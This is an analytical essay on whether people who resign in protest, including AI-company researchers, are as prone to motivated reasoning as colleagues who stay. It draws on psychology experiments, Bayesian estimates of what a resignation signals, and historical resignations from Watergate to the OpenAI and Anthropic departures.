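# Self-serving bias and motivated reasoning in people who resign in protest

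## Protest resignation and the charge of bias

To resign in protest is to leave a post over an objection to what the organisation does, and to say so publicly. Diplomats, prosecutors and, more recently, researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies have done this. They usually leave behind colleagues who share many of their objections but keep their jobs. Here, a "leaver" is an insider with serious objections who resigns, and a "stayer" is one with similar objections who remains.

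When people stay in an organisation they object to and say they can do more good from inside, critics often accuse them of deceiving themselves so that they can keep work, pay and colleagues they like. But people who resign in protest also want to have achieved something by leaving, to be free of blame and to be proved right. The question is whether these wishes distort their judgement as much as the wish to stay distorts the judgement of those who remain.

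### Exit combined with voice

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organisation or state goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Most of his examples of exit are silent. He wrote that the Europeans who emigrated to America had no thought of improving the societies they left. But he thought the hippies of his own day withdrew from ordinary society so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice. A protest resignation also combines the two, since the person leaves and uses the departure to speak out.

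A public statement of reasons separates a protest resignation from a quiet departure. In 1970 Anthony Lake and three other aides to the US National Security Adviser, Henry Kissinger, quit over the invasion of Cambodia and did not publicise their reasons. In 1992 George Kenney, a State Department official who handled Yugoslav affairs, quit over American inaction in Bosnia, and his resignation letter was front-page news. The Intercept reported both cases in 2017, and on the definition used here only Kenney's was a protest resignation. The public statement can also come after the departure. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gave his reasons two weeks after leaving the company. He had planned to write about the decision at some point, but brought the essay forward because a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and accused Anthropic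 and OpenAI of gambling with the public's safety. BNN Bloomberg reported the accusation in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

Whistleblowing is separate from resigning in protest. It means disclosing information about wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, whether or not one leaves. In January 1993 the New York Times published a leaked intelligence assessment that Serbian forces were still running 135 prison camps. As far as anyone knows, the leaker did not resign. Jon Western, the State Department analyst who had written the assessment the day before, resigned over Bosnia that year without disclosing information. He told The Intercept that he was glad someone had leaked the assessment, but that he would not have felt comfortable doing it himself.

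In a 1974 follow-up article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described every "political animal" as part ideologue and part seeker of rewards, and wrote that similar mixed motives lie behind resignations from public office.

### How a wish affects a belief

Self-serving bias is a tendency to judge causes, motives and results in ways that flatter oneself. In the best-studied form, people take credit for their successes and, to a lesser extent, deny responsibility for their failures. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, treated this as one instance of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence.

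On her account, motivated reasoning works through ordinary thinking. People who want a conclusion search memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it better. They then accept the conclusion if the case looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. They feel objective throughout because they don't notice that their search was selective, or that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. But they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits."

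Kunda describes an experiment she ran with Sanitioso and Fong in which people's wishes changed how they rated themselves, but what they knew about themselves limited the change. The researchers led some extraverts and some introverts to think that extraversion was beneficial, and led others of each type to think the same of introversion. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial. Yet in every condition, the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

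People's wishes should therefore influence their judgments most when the facts are ambiguous. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, in a 1989 study that Kunda cites, found that people more readily rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clearly defined ones, and do so less when they have to use a specific definition. A person's influence inside a company and the effect of their resignation are both very ambiguous. Both depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens after an act and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

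### The charge against stayers

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, made the charge of bias against people who stay at frontier AI companies, and began with his own case. In an open letter in *Transformer*, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", he wrote that he had long minimised colleagues' warnings and continued his research, "believing what I needed to believe." He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would find the fixes in time. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote, the cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct) became too much.

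This fits Kunda's description closely. Bengio had reasons that were respectable enough to last for years, and he dropped them when a working system made them hard to maintain. But his confession is limited as evidence about staff at AI companies. Staying in a line of research he loved differs from staying with an employer in the hope of steering it. He also diagnoses his old reasoning after changing his mind, when the old beliefs look wrong to him anyway.

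Bengio says that he does not mean to judge people who stay, and he concedes that they have "real reasons to continue", chiefly that they have far more information and resources than the public. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you." Because he is recruiting for his own organisation, he has an interest in advising people to quit. That is a reason to check his argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

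The self-deception that critics see in stayers takes more than one form. In January Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the big laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, think they can do good with AI only by staying among the leaders. This is the familiar belief in one's own influence, held by a whole firm. Coxon, quoted in the letter, describes something closer to fatalism among his former colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own piece of it as safe as they could. Believing that one has a great deal of influence is nearly the opposite of believing that nobody can influence the race, but either belief makes it easier to stay.

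Some people who stay may hold no false belief about their influence. *Should You Resign?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described how staying corrupts people who would refuse one big betrayal. It appeared in January 2026, after at least six US prosecutors had resigned over political pressure in a case about a killing by an immigration agent. Those who stay attend the meetings and sign the forms, and after enough small concessions they do what they would never have agreed to on their first day. Their standards drift, though they may still see the facts clearly. The post nonetheless favoured staying, on the ground that voice was more effective than exit at that moment.

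### The same charge against leavers

The mirror-image charge is that people who resign in protest overestimate what resigning signals or achieves, mistake their wish to avoid complicity for a judgement about consequences, and later tell the story so that events seem to prove them right.

The signal value of a resignation is how much it should change an informed observer's belief about the organisation. There are good reasons to think it can be high. Marginal Revolution points out that someone who gives up a lot shows that the issue must be important, and that a public exit can make a problem common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows about it. But leavers may overestimate this value, and Hirschman's work on protest movements suggests a motive. He argued that taking part in a public cause can be a reward in itself, "the next best thing" to having the policy one wants,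 and that a person who is unsure of success may find relief in the certainty of having taken part. He added that an activist may come to believe that his own contribution decides the outcome. A leaver with a statement to publish is in much the same position.

The clean-hands motive is the wish not to take part in a wrong, whether or not refusing reduces it. According to the same blog post, some utilitarians call this moral self-indulgence. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended such refusals as fidelity to a person's deepest commitments. This dispute is about values, so someone who resigns saying "I will not do this, whatever difference it makes" has made no factual error. Bias can enter if that person then concludes that refusing also does the most good.

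A vindication story is an account, given after the event, in which later developments show that the leaver was right to go. Hirschman described something similar in emigrants. After breaking ties and working to start again, he wrote, they feel a strong compulsion to like the new country. They see it as the greatest on earth and the old one as "more abominable than ever." He offered this as an observation, without measurements. He also expected people who had sacrificed a lot to get into a country to postpone admitting any qualms about it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who worked for years to join a leading laboratory may be slow to admit doubts about it.

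Neither side is well placed to accuse the other of bias. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how values affect the way people interpret evidence, said in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. He also said that it may lead us to notice motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us.

### What would show a bias

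Most accusations of this kind cite only a motive, such as owning stock options or wanting to be a hero. A motive shows that someone had a reason to get the answer wrong, but not that they did. The forum post *Motivated Reasoning as Bias* starts from two features that make a way of thinking a bias, that it departs from the truth and that it does so regularly, and each needs its own evidence. In practice, that means finding a belief that departs from a benchmark in the direction that flatters the believer. The benchmark might be how often such predictions come true, what people with the same evidence and no stake conclude, or the believer's own earlier estimate, if that has changed without new information.

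Kunda opens with an objection that dominated the field in the 1970s, that people may draw self-serving conclusions simply because these seem more plausible given what they already believe. Someone who resigns after long thinking the company reckless will expect a scandal to follow, whether or not they want one. A comparison with people who held the same prior beliefs but had no stake in the answer is therefore especially useful, because it helps separate the effect of motivation from that of prior belief.

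Suppose an engineer wants to leave a company that has promised to run a safety test before its next release. She puts the chance that the company will skip the test at 90 per cent. Disinterested people who have read the same documents put it at 60 per cent, and suppose they are correct. If the company then skips the test, she was right about what it would do, but her estimate was still 30 points too high in the direction that suited her. Nobody could detect that error from one outcome. If a hundred engineers in her position all said 90 per cent, however, about forty of them would see the company run the test, when their estimates implied about ten.

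According to The Intercept, all four State Department officials who resigned over Bosnia in the early 1990s got far more attention than they had expected. If their memory is sound after more than twenty years, they underestimated the publicity their resignations would bring, whereas the charge of bias implies that they would overestimate it. This doesn't show whether they also underestimated their effect on policy.

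### Three meanings of "equally prone"

A colleague of the engineer who has the same documents and wants to stay might put the chance at 30 per cent. Whether the two are equally prone to bias depends on what "equally prone" means.

Saying that a person who resigns and a colleague are equally biased can mean that they are equally susceptible, so that a wish of a given strength would move either person's belief by the same amount. Kunda's mechanism applies to any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, including a wish that serves a good cause, so equal susceptibility is a sensible starting assumption. It could be wrong, because people who resign on principle select themselves and may differ from their colleagues in temperament.

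Equal bias can also mean errors of the same size. The engineer and her colleague are equally biased in this sense, because each is 30 points out. Real leavers and stayers need not be, even if they are equally susceptible, because their wishes differ in strength and so does the evidence that restrains them. Stayers see more of the organisation from inside, which can correct a comfortable belief or supply more material for it. Leavers have to defend themselves in public, but this may do little to reduce their bias. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, expecting to justify a judgement to others reduced bias only when people were told before they saw the information, not after. Leavers have usually absorbed most of the evidence long before they write a public statement.

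The third meaning is that both errors do equal harm. If the colleague's 30 per cent keeps him quiet and the company skips the test, it may release a dangerous system without a warning he could have given. If the engineer leaves over a test that the company was going to run, she loses a job and the company loses a careful employee. Enough departures like hers produce adverse selection, in which an organisation's staff gets worse because its most scrupulous members leave. These harms may not be equal, and which is larger depends on the post and on who fills it next.

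### How directly anyone has studied leavers

There is little direct research on people who resign in protest. In 1974 Hirschman reported that two professors, Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, had compiled all resignations since 1900 from the cabinet and certain other top posts in the United States and Britain. They wanted to know whether officials who left with a reasoned public dissent and those who left silently differed in how often they returned to office. The Intercept, which found "little hard data" on the subject, cites a 1975 study that appears to have come from this work. In that study, 34 resignations of high-level officials between 1900 and 1970 involved some public protest, and only one of those who protested later returned to an equal or higher post.

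Those figures show that protest was rare and usually ended a career in high office. They don't cover what the officials believed their exits would achieve, or whether they were right. A direct test would record predictions from leavers and stayers with similar objections before anyone left, then compare both sets with what happened. Without such a test, much of the evidence on leavers' biases has to come from other situations, such as people rating their own personalities in a laboratory or emigrants judging the country they left. This is good evidence that a mechanism exists, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in someone who has given up a career and publicly explained why.

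## What a resignation tells outsiders, and how leavers misjudge it

Outsiders cannot read a company's internal test results or sit in on its meetings, but they can see that someone who did both has quit. How much the resignation should change their minds depends on who else would have quit, and why.

### When giving something up is informative

Economists call an act a costly signal when its cost makes it believable. Marginal Revolution relied on this idea in its point about people who give up a lot. Anyone can complain about an employer for free, so people complain about small problems as well as large ones, but fewer will give up a salary over a small problem. A resignation is informative if people who see real danger are more likely to resign than people who don't. The cost contributes indirectly, by helping to create that difference. If both groups were equally likely to resign, an outsider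 would learn nothing from a resignation, however much pay the person had given up.

Giving up the same salary is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. An engineer who has sold her shares and has another offer risks much less than a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa, and outsiders usually can't tell which of them has just resigned.

People who protest can sacrifice something other than money. Robinson (2018), in *Danger Close*, a dissertation on American military leaders and public opinion, treats an officer's public opposition to the president as a sacrifice because it breaks a professional norm. He predicted that such opposition would sway the public more than statements of support, which may only show that an officer is doing what the job requires. He drew on work by Baum and Groeling, who found that criticism of a president from his own party influences the public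 far more than statements people expected. By the same reasoning, a resignation should count for more when it comes from a researcher who had defended the company for years than from a known critic, who might have left whatever the company did.

### How much one resignation should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into numbers. With the bar read as "given that", it runs:

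P(unsafe | resigns) = P(resigns | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(resigns | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(resigns | safe) × P(safe)]

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is seriously unsafe. She also thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that a particular informed employee would resign in protest if it is unsafe, and a 2 per cent chance if it is safe, since some people see danger where there is none. She then learns that this employee has resigned in protest. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe, and the employee would resign at 6 of the unsafe ones and 18 of the safe ones. So 6 of the 24 resignations would happen at unsafe companies, and her estimate of the chance that this company is unsafe rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

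The numbers are invented, and only the ratio of 6 to 2 affects this result, but they show that a resignation can be real evidence and still leave the company more likely safe than not. An outsider who started at 50 per cent would have ended at 75.

People also leave because they are exhausted, have lost an argument about promotion or have a better offer. Suppose another 10 per cent of employees would leave for such reasons whether or not the company is safe, and that outsiders can't tell their departures from protest. The chance that an employee leaves is now 16 per cent if the company is unsafe and 12 per cent if it is safe. Among the 1,000 companies, that makes 16 departures at unsafe ones and 108 at safe ones, so a departure raises the probability that the company is unsafe only to about 13 per cent. Outsiders learn less from the protesters, even though they are just as sincere as before.

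### Counting the people who stay

The 25 per cent figure applies when the outsider picked out the employee in advance, but journalists write about whoever has resigned. Suppose the company has 100 equally well-informed employees who decide independently, and each has a 6 per cent chance of resigning in protest if the company is unsafe and a 2 per cent chance if it is safe. The chance that at least one resigns in protest is then 99.8 per cent if the company is unsafe and 87 per cent if it is safe. An outsider who learns only that somebody has resigned in protest should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the company is unsafe from 10 per cent to about 11.

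If the outsider learns that exactly one person resigned and 99 stayed, she should worry less than she did at the start. She should have expected about six resignations if the company was unsafe and about two if it was safe. The chance of exactly one is 27 per cent at a safe company and 1.3 per cent at an unsafe one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the company is unsafe is now about 0.5 per cent. Each stayer is weak evidence of safety, because 94 per cent of employees would stay even at an unsafe company, but about 26 stayers cancel out one resignation. On the same assumptions, the probability that the company is unsafe would be 5 per cent after three resignations, 14 per cent after four and 62 per cent after six.

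The political scientist Susanne Lohmann reached a similar result about crowds in the 1990s, using a game-theoretic model that she applied to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 and 1990. In her model, a protest's political effect depends on how turnout compares with what people expected, not just on the size of the crowd. The public also discounts the turnout of extremists, because they would probably have marched anyway.

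The calculation for 100 employees fails when stayers share the leaver's worry but stay for other reasons, such as money or the hope of influencing what the company does. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously and still works there. If the calculation were taken at face value, the managers of any company with low turnover could claim that their staff had vouched for its safety.

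Suppose nine in ten of the people who would otherwise have resigned in protest stay for the pay and the influence they hope to have, at safe and unsafe companies alike. The chance that an informed employee resigns is then 0.6 per cent if the company is unsafe and 0.2 per cent if it is safe. The ratio is still three to one, but an outsider should no longer expect even one resignation from 100 employees. If exactly one employee resigns, the probability that the company is unsafe rises from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, whereas with the earlier numbers it fell to 0.5 per cent. An outsider who has no idea how strongly pay and hope of influence keep people from resigning, and considers the two pairs of numbers equally likely, ends at about 8 per cent, so she learns very little from the resignation.

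The other assumptions are doubtful too. Many of the 100 may never have seen the relevant evidence. If only ten had seen it and one of those ten resigned, the original figures of 6 and 2 per cent would give a probability of about 19 per cent. Colleagues also talk to one another and may have shares that vest on the same schedule, so 99 decisions to stay can reflect far fewer independent judgements.

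Departures can also depend on one another. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026), a study of mass resignations at academic journals, treats leaving as a coordination problem. Editors who want to start a rival journal need enough colleagues to leave with them, so departures should be either nearly total or scattered. When the publisher Elsevier decided in July 2026 not to keep on the chief editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, the other editors resigned, and so did 58 of the 62 advisory editors. Outsiders would be wrong to count those as 58 separate judgments of Elsevier. Publishers don't usually employ advisory editors, so most of them probably gave up a position of some prestige but not their livelihood.

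In Cumming's model, an owner who expects a damaging walkout backs down before anyone resigns, so outsiders never see most of those disputes. They see resignations only when the owner wanted the change more than it feared the loss, or underestimated how ready people were to leave. A visible resignation is therefore also some evidence about management's priorities or its judgment of its staff.

### What the audience cannot see

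A leaver doesn't have to infer her own reasons for resigning. She remembers the test result, the meeting where a manager dismissed it and the months of argument that followed, so to her the resignation can hardly mean anything else. Outsiders see only the resignation, which has several possible explanations. In the example, she may expect them to reach 25 per cent, or even to come close to her own much higher estimate, but a sensible outsider who can't tell protest from exhaustion stops at 13 per cent.

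A public letter should close part of this gap, and it helps most when it contains facts that others can check or when the writer has visibly given something up. Otherwise, a letter is easy to write once someone has decided to go, and a person who leaves after losing a promotion can write a principled one too. Even a sincere letter can leave readers unsure which reason was decisive. The US prosecutors who resigned in January 2026 cited political interference, the exclusion of state police and the diversion of resources from fraud cases, and an outsider can't tell which of these would have been enough.

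Some resignations leave outsiders in little doubt about the reason. In 1973 the US Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Marginal Revolution compared this to lighting a beacon, but doubted that anyone would answer one today. Outsiders knew what the order was and could see that Richardson left because of it. An engineer who leaves because safety standards have slipped over two years can't point to a single order as the reason.

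Audiences also explain resignations in their own way. In survey experiments, Robinson found that Americans considered retired military leaders less credible when they became political activists, but only if the leaders were on the other political side. A reader who already thinks AI safety researchers are alarmists can dismiss a resignation in the same way.

### The spotlight effect

Most people are bad at seeing themselves as an audience does, so leavers are likely to misjudge how their resignation looks to outsiders. *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment* (Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky, 2000) reports five studies on whether people overestimate how much others notice them. In the first, 15 Cornell students each put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students there would have found embarrassing. Each then briefly entered a room where other students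 were filling in questionnaires. On average, the wearers guessed that 46 per cent of the people in the room could say who was on the shirt, but only 23 per cent could. Other students who watched a video of the scene gave much lower estimates than the wearers, which suggests that the error came from wearing the shirt rather than from a general belief that people are observant.

The second study used shirts the wearers were pleased to be seen in, with pictures of Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King. The wearers guessed that 48 per cent of observers would notice who was pictured, but only 8 per cent did. The researchers suspected that observers noticed even less this time because their questionnaire was more absorbing.

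The third study is closer to a dispute at work. In 42 small groups, 193 students spent half an hour discussing the problems of inner cities and drafting a policy statement. Each then estimated how the rest of the group would rank everyone's contributions. On all six measures, people expected to stand out more than they did, but some of the errors were small. They expected the others to credit them with 23 per cent of the talking, and the actual figure was 21. They overestimated their rank for advancing the discussion by only 0.15 of a place. When people thought they had done a lot to advance it, their groups generally agreed. So people who make a serious contribution may overestimate how much others notice it by less than the T-shirt figures suggest.

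Gilovich and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring. People start from how vivid the thing is to them, then adjust too little for other people's weaker interest. In a fourth study, most wearers who had considered another number before answering had first thought of a higher one. In a fifth, some students wore the Manilow shirt for 15 minutes before entering the room, so they had time to get used to it. They guessed 37 per cent, while those who went straight in guessed 51 per cent. If resignations work the same way, a leaver's expectations should be most inflated on the day she publishes her letter. The researchers also suggest that the error can reverse for things people do without thinking. Smokers, for example, often underestimate how much their smoke bothers others.

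People can overestimate how much others notice them without wanting to flatter themselves. The students overestimated how much others noticed an embarrassing shirt and their own slips of the tongue, though they presumably hoped nobody would notice either. A leaver who expects too much attention may be making the same ordinary mistake, so her overestimate alone would not show self-serving bias.

### The illusion of transparency

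People also tend to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and feelings. In *The illusion of transparency*, Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In another of their experiments, people who kept a straight face while tasting pleasant and foul drinks overestimated how well observers could tell which was which. However, research by Rai, Mitchell and Faelling found that people often overestimate how well anyone can tell lies from truth, so the liars' error may come partly from a general belief about lying.

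Liars and drink-tasters were trying to hide something, whereas a leaver wants people to understand her. But Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners could discern those preferences.

Putting the reasons in writing may not solve the problem. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reviews four experiments by Keysar in which people read about a conversation that ended in an ambiguous remark. Some of them had private information that made the remark look sarcastic, and they were more likely to think the person it was addressed to would hear the sarcasm too. Resignation letters are often ambiguous as well. Someone who sat through the meetings would read "I can no longer support the direction of the company" as a precise accusation, but a stranger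 could think it was about strategy or pay.

The same illusion affects people who stay. Gilovich and colleagues describe witnesses to a possible emergency who act calm to avoid looking alarmist. Each assumes that his own worry shows, so he takes the others' calm as real. Worried employees who stay could misread one another in this way and conclude that hardly anyone else objects. An outsider makes the same mistake by assuming that 99 employees who stay have no worries.

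### The case for underestimated influence

Bohns and Flynn (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, argue for the opposite error. Their main evidence is a set of experiments that Flynn and Lake published in 2008 (Lake is Bohns's earlier name). Participants estimated how many strangers they would have to approach before one agreed to lend a phone, fill in a questionnaire or give to charity, and then made the requests. Strangers were about twice as likely to agree as participants expected. In a later study by Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu, participants asked other people to vandalise a library book, and again greatly underestimated how likely those people were to agree. The people asking had not appreciated how uncomfortable it is to say no. When researchers repeated one of the 2008 studies in the United States and China, the Chinese participants predicted more accurately,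 though they still guessed too low.

Bohns and Flynn apply this to whistleblowing. They suggest that employees who underestimate their influence may stay silent, or may take a complaint outside before trying their managers and colleagues. But they also predict that people will overestimate their influence when they have little of it, as when many other pressures act on the person they want to influence, and when they compare themselves with the average person. They base these predictions on related research, such as a 2011 experiment by Gino, Sharek and Moore in which people had a high degree of control over an annoying timer that blanked their screens, but underestimated how much.

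### Which result fits a public resignation

In the experiments on requests, one person asked another, face to face, for something the other could grant on the spot. Most readers of a published resignation letter, by contrast, can ignore it without embarrassment. The few who could act on it, such as a chief executive or a legislator, also hear from investors, competitors and their own staff. Bohns and Flynn themselves expect people to overestimate their influence in these conditions.

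The illusion of transparency fits a public resignation better, because the leaver struggles to get other people to understand reasons she knows first-hand. The negotiators are the closest comparison, because they wanted to be understood and still misjudged how well they had been. But none of these people had given up a job, and nobody has measured how large the error is in someone who has.

The spotlight effect applies less well to resignations. Observers in the T-shirt studies had questionnaires to fill in and no reason to look up, whereas journalists can make people notice a resignation. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew wide attention, and the officials who resigned over Bosnia remembered getting more attention than they had expected. But people can notice a protest without changing their minds. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*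 (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments run during a German national election. People who learned how many had joined the demonstrations rated the movement as more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions stayed the same. A single resignation differs from a mass demonstration, and an insider may know things that a crowd does not. Still, a leaver could underestimate the coverage and overestimate how many readers will conclude that the company is unsafe.

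Feaver (2017) argues in *Resign in Protest?* that people exaggerate the benefits when they call for military officers to be more willing to resign in protest. The transparency experiments suggest how sincere people could exaggerate the signal a resignation sends, even with no wish to be heroes.

The findings on requests apply much better before anyone resigns, when an employee could ask a manager to delay a release or ask colleagues to sign a joint letter. If she underestimates her chance of a yes and overestimates how well outsiders will understand her exit, she has two reasons to leave too early. If she instead stays to have influence, but never makes the request because she expects a refusal, the first error may lead her to waste influence she has.

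## What protest resignations change, outside and inside

Whether people who resign in protest expect too much depends on what such resignations usually achieve, and hardly anyone has counted the results. The fullest attempt is Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's book *Resignation in Protest* (1975).

### A count of officials who protested

Weisband and Franck studied officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 from posts at or above the rank of assistant secretary in US federal departments, or from senior White House posts. They excluded anyone who had probably left because of illness or old age. Officials counted as protesters if they publicly criticised the government between six months before resigning and two years after. Shapiro (1976) explained in *Book Review*, a critical assessment for a Canadian law journal, that the criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable".

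Of the 389 Americans who met these conditions, 34 protested. In Britain, 42 of 78 did. The figures below come from a review of the book in the journal of the American diplomats' association (AFSA, 1975).

| How they left | Number | Later regained an equal or higher full-time post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, public protest | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| United States, quietly | 355 | 73 (21%) |
| Britain, public protest | 42 | 19 (45%) |
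| Britain, quietly | 36 | 15 (42%) |

If the American protesters had returned to office at the same rate as the quiet leavers, about seven of them would have done so instead of one. In Britain, protest made almost no difference to the rate of return. Weisband and Franck attribute this to Parliament. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in the Commons, and with it a platform and a political career, while an American appointee usually goes back to private life.

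Shapiro doubted that the figures showed a penalty for protesting. A protester may have stayed out of office because a different party took over, or because he was too disillusioned to want another post. His objection to the causal claim is fair, but a gap of one against seven would still be worth knowing for anyone writing a resignation letter.

The table has a bigger limitation as a check on leavers' hopes, because it records what happened to their careers, not to the policies they opposed. Weisband and Franck thought a protest resignation was good for public debate whether or not it changed the policy, so they had little reason to score each one as a success or a failure. A leaver can therefore use existing counts to form a reasonable expectation about her own career, but they include no success rate for changing policy.

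Public protest is also much more common than it used to be. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than a hundred federal officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. In *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, the American watchdog group CREW counted 72 early in his second term. These counts include career officials, whom Weisband and Franck left out, so they aren't directly comparable with the 34. Still, each resignation stands out less when there are dozens of them.

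Many of Clark's officials did not claim that leaving would change anything. In their letters and newspaper articles, some wrote that they wanted to avoid taking part in abuses, some that they wanted to distance themselves from the president, and some that carrying on had become futile. Their resignations alone are not evidence that they overrated their influence.

### Iraq, nuclear power and missile defence

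There is no success rate for protest resignations, so the evidence on whether they change policy has to come from individual cases. Robin Cook, the Leader of the House of Commons, resigned from the British cabinet in March 2003 over the coming invasion of Iraq. In his resignation speech he urged MPs to stop the deployment of troops. Some of them gave him a standing ovation, but the Commons approved the war the next day.

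Many Labour MPs voted against their own government, but more than a hundred had rebelled three weeks earlier. The revolt grew in between, perhaps because of Cook's resignation and perhaps because Britain and the United States had failed to get a second United Nations resolution. Cook told the Commons that, as a minister, he had insisted that MPs get a vote on the war. If that insistence mattered, he may have achieved more as a minister than by resigning.

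In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, quit General Electric's nuclear division and said publicly that nuclear power was too dangerous. They campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants. Voters rejected it that June by about two to one, but shortly before the vote the state legislature had passed milder laws, including one that blocked new plants until there was an approved way to dispose of the waste.

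The engineers probably added to the pressure on legislators, but the ballot measure existed before they resigned and would have worried the industry's supporters anyway. American utilities soon stopped ordering reactors, which was closer to what the engineers wanted. But orders had begun to fall before 1976, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many more people against nuclear power.

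David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Judging by his published essays, he hoped to convince others that the system could not work as promised. He started a long argument among computer scientists, but the panel concluded later that year that the software was feasible, and the government kept funding the programme.

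The United States gave up the original plan in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and physicists had raised serious doubts about the weapons themselves, so it's hard to say what Parnas's argument contributed. The panel's report is easier to connect with his resignation, because the panel wrote it without its strongest critic. But as a lone dissenter, he might well have lost the argument if he had stayed.

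### The cases people remember

Americans remember Elliot Richardson's 1973 resignation as the one that worked. Shapiro credits Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, with helping to force President Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, bringing about the appointment of a new special prosecutor, and giving the impeachment inquiry its initial momentum. But Nixon also had the man investigating him fired, and the public might have been nearly as angry about that if Richardson had stayed in office.

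Even this result, the best-known success of a protest resignation, depended partly on someone who stayed. Robert Bork, the next in line at the Justice Department, carried out the order to fire Archibald Cox. He later testified that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both thought he should then remain, to give the department some continuity. Bork kept the special prosecutor's team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it, which Shapiro considered an important part of the successful prosecution.

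Anyone who judges a resignation's likely effect from famous examples will start with too high an estimate. The Intercept described the 1970 resignations over Cambodia as "quiet and unnoticed", and people rarely cite them when they argue about whether to quit. Few readers could name any of the 72 officials on CREW's list.

Memory can also mislead in the other direction, because a successful threat to resign leaves no resignation to remember. Clark found that exit was most powerful when senior officials jointly threatened to go. In January 2021, for example, the leaders of the Justice Department told President Trump that they would resign if he put Jeffrey Clark, an official who supported his false claims of election fraud, in charge of the department. Trump backed down and nobody had to leave. Cumming's model of journal editors predicts this pattern, which suggests that people may overrate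 resignations and underrate threats to resign.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Frontier AI companies also had a series of resignations before 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company needed to put safety first. His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

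OpenAI disbanded the team that Leike and Sutskever had led, and its board set up a new safety committee. The clearest change that month, though a narrow one, came after journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The departures gave journalists a reason to investigate, but the documents the journalists published embarrassed the company more directly than any resignation had.

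Lichtenberg suggests that much of the public saw the affair as an internal company drama because it came six months after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. If so, this is the problem described in the previous section, where outsiders have a more familiar explanation for a departure than the leaver's own. Leike joined Anthropic and continued his research there.

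### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation led Joe Benton to publish his own reasons early, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

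The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives a precise account of Coxon's argument. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making that decision alone, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

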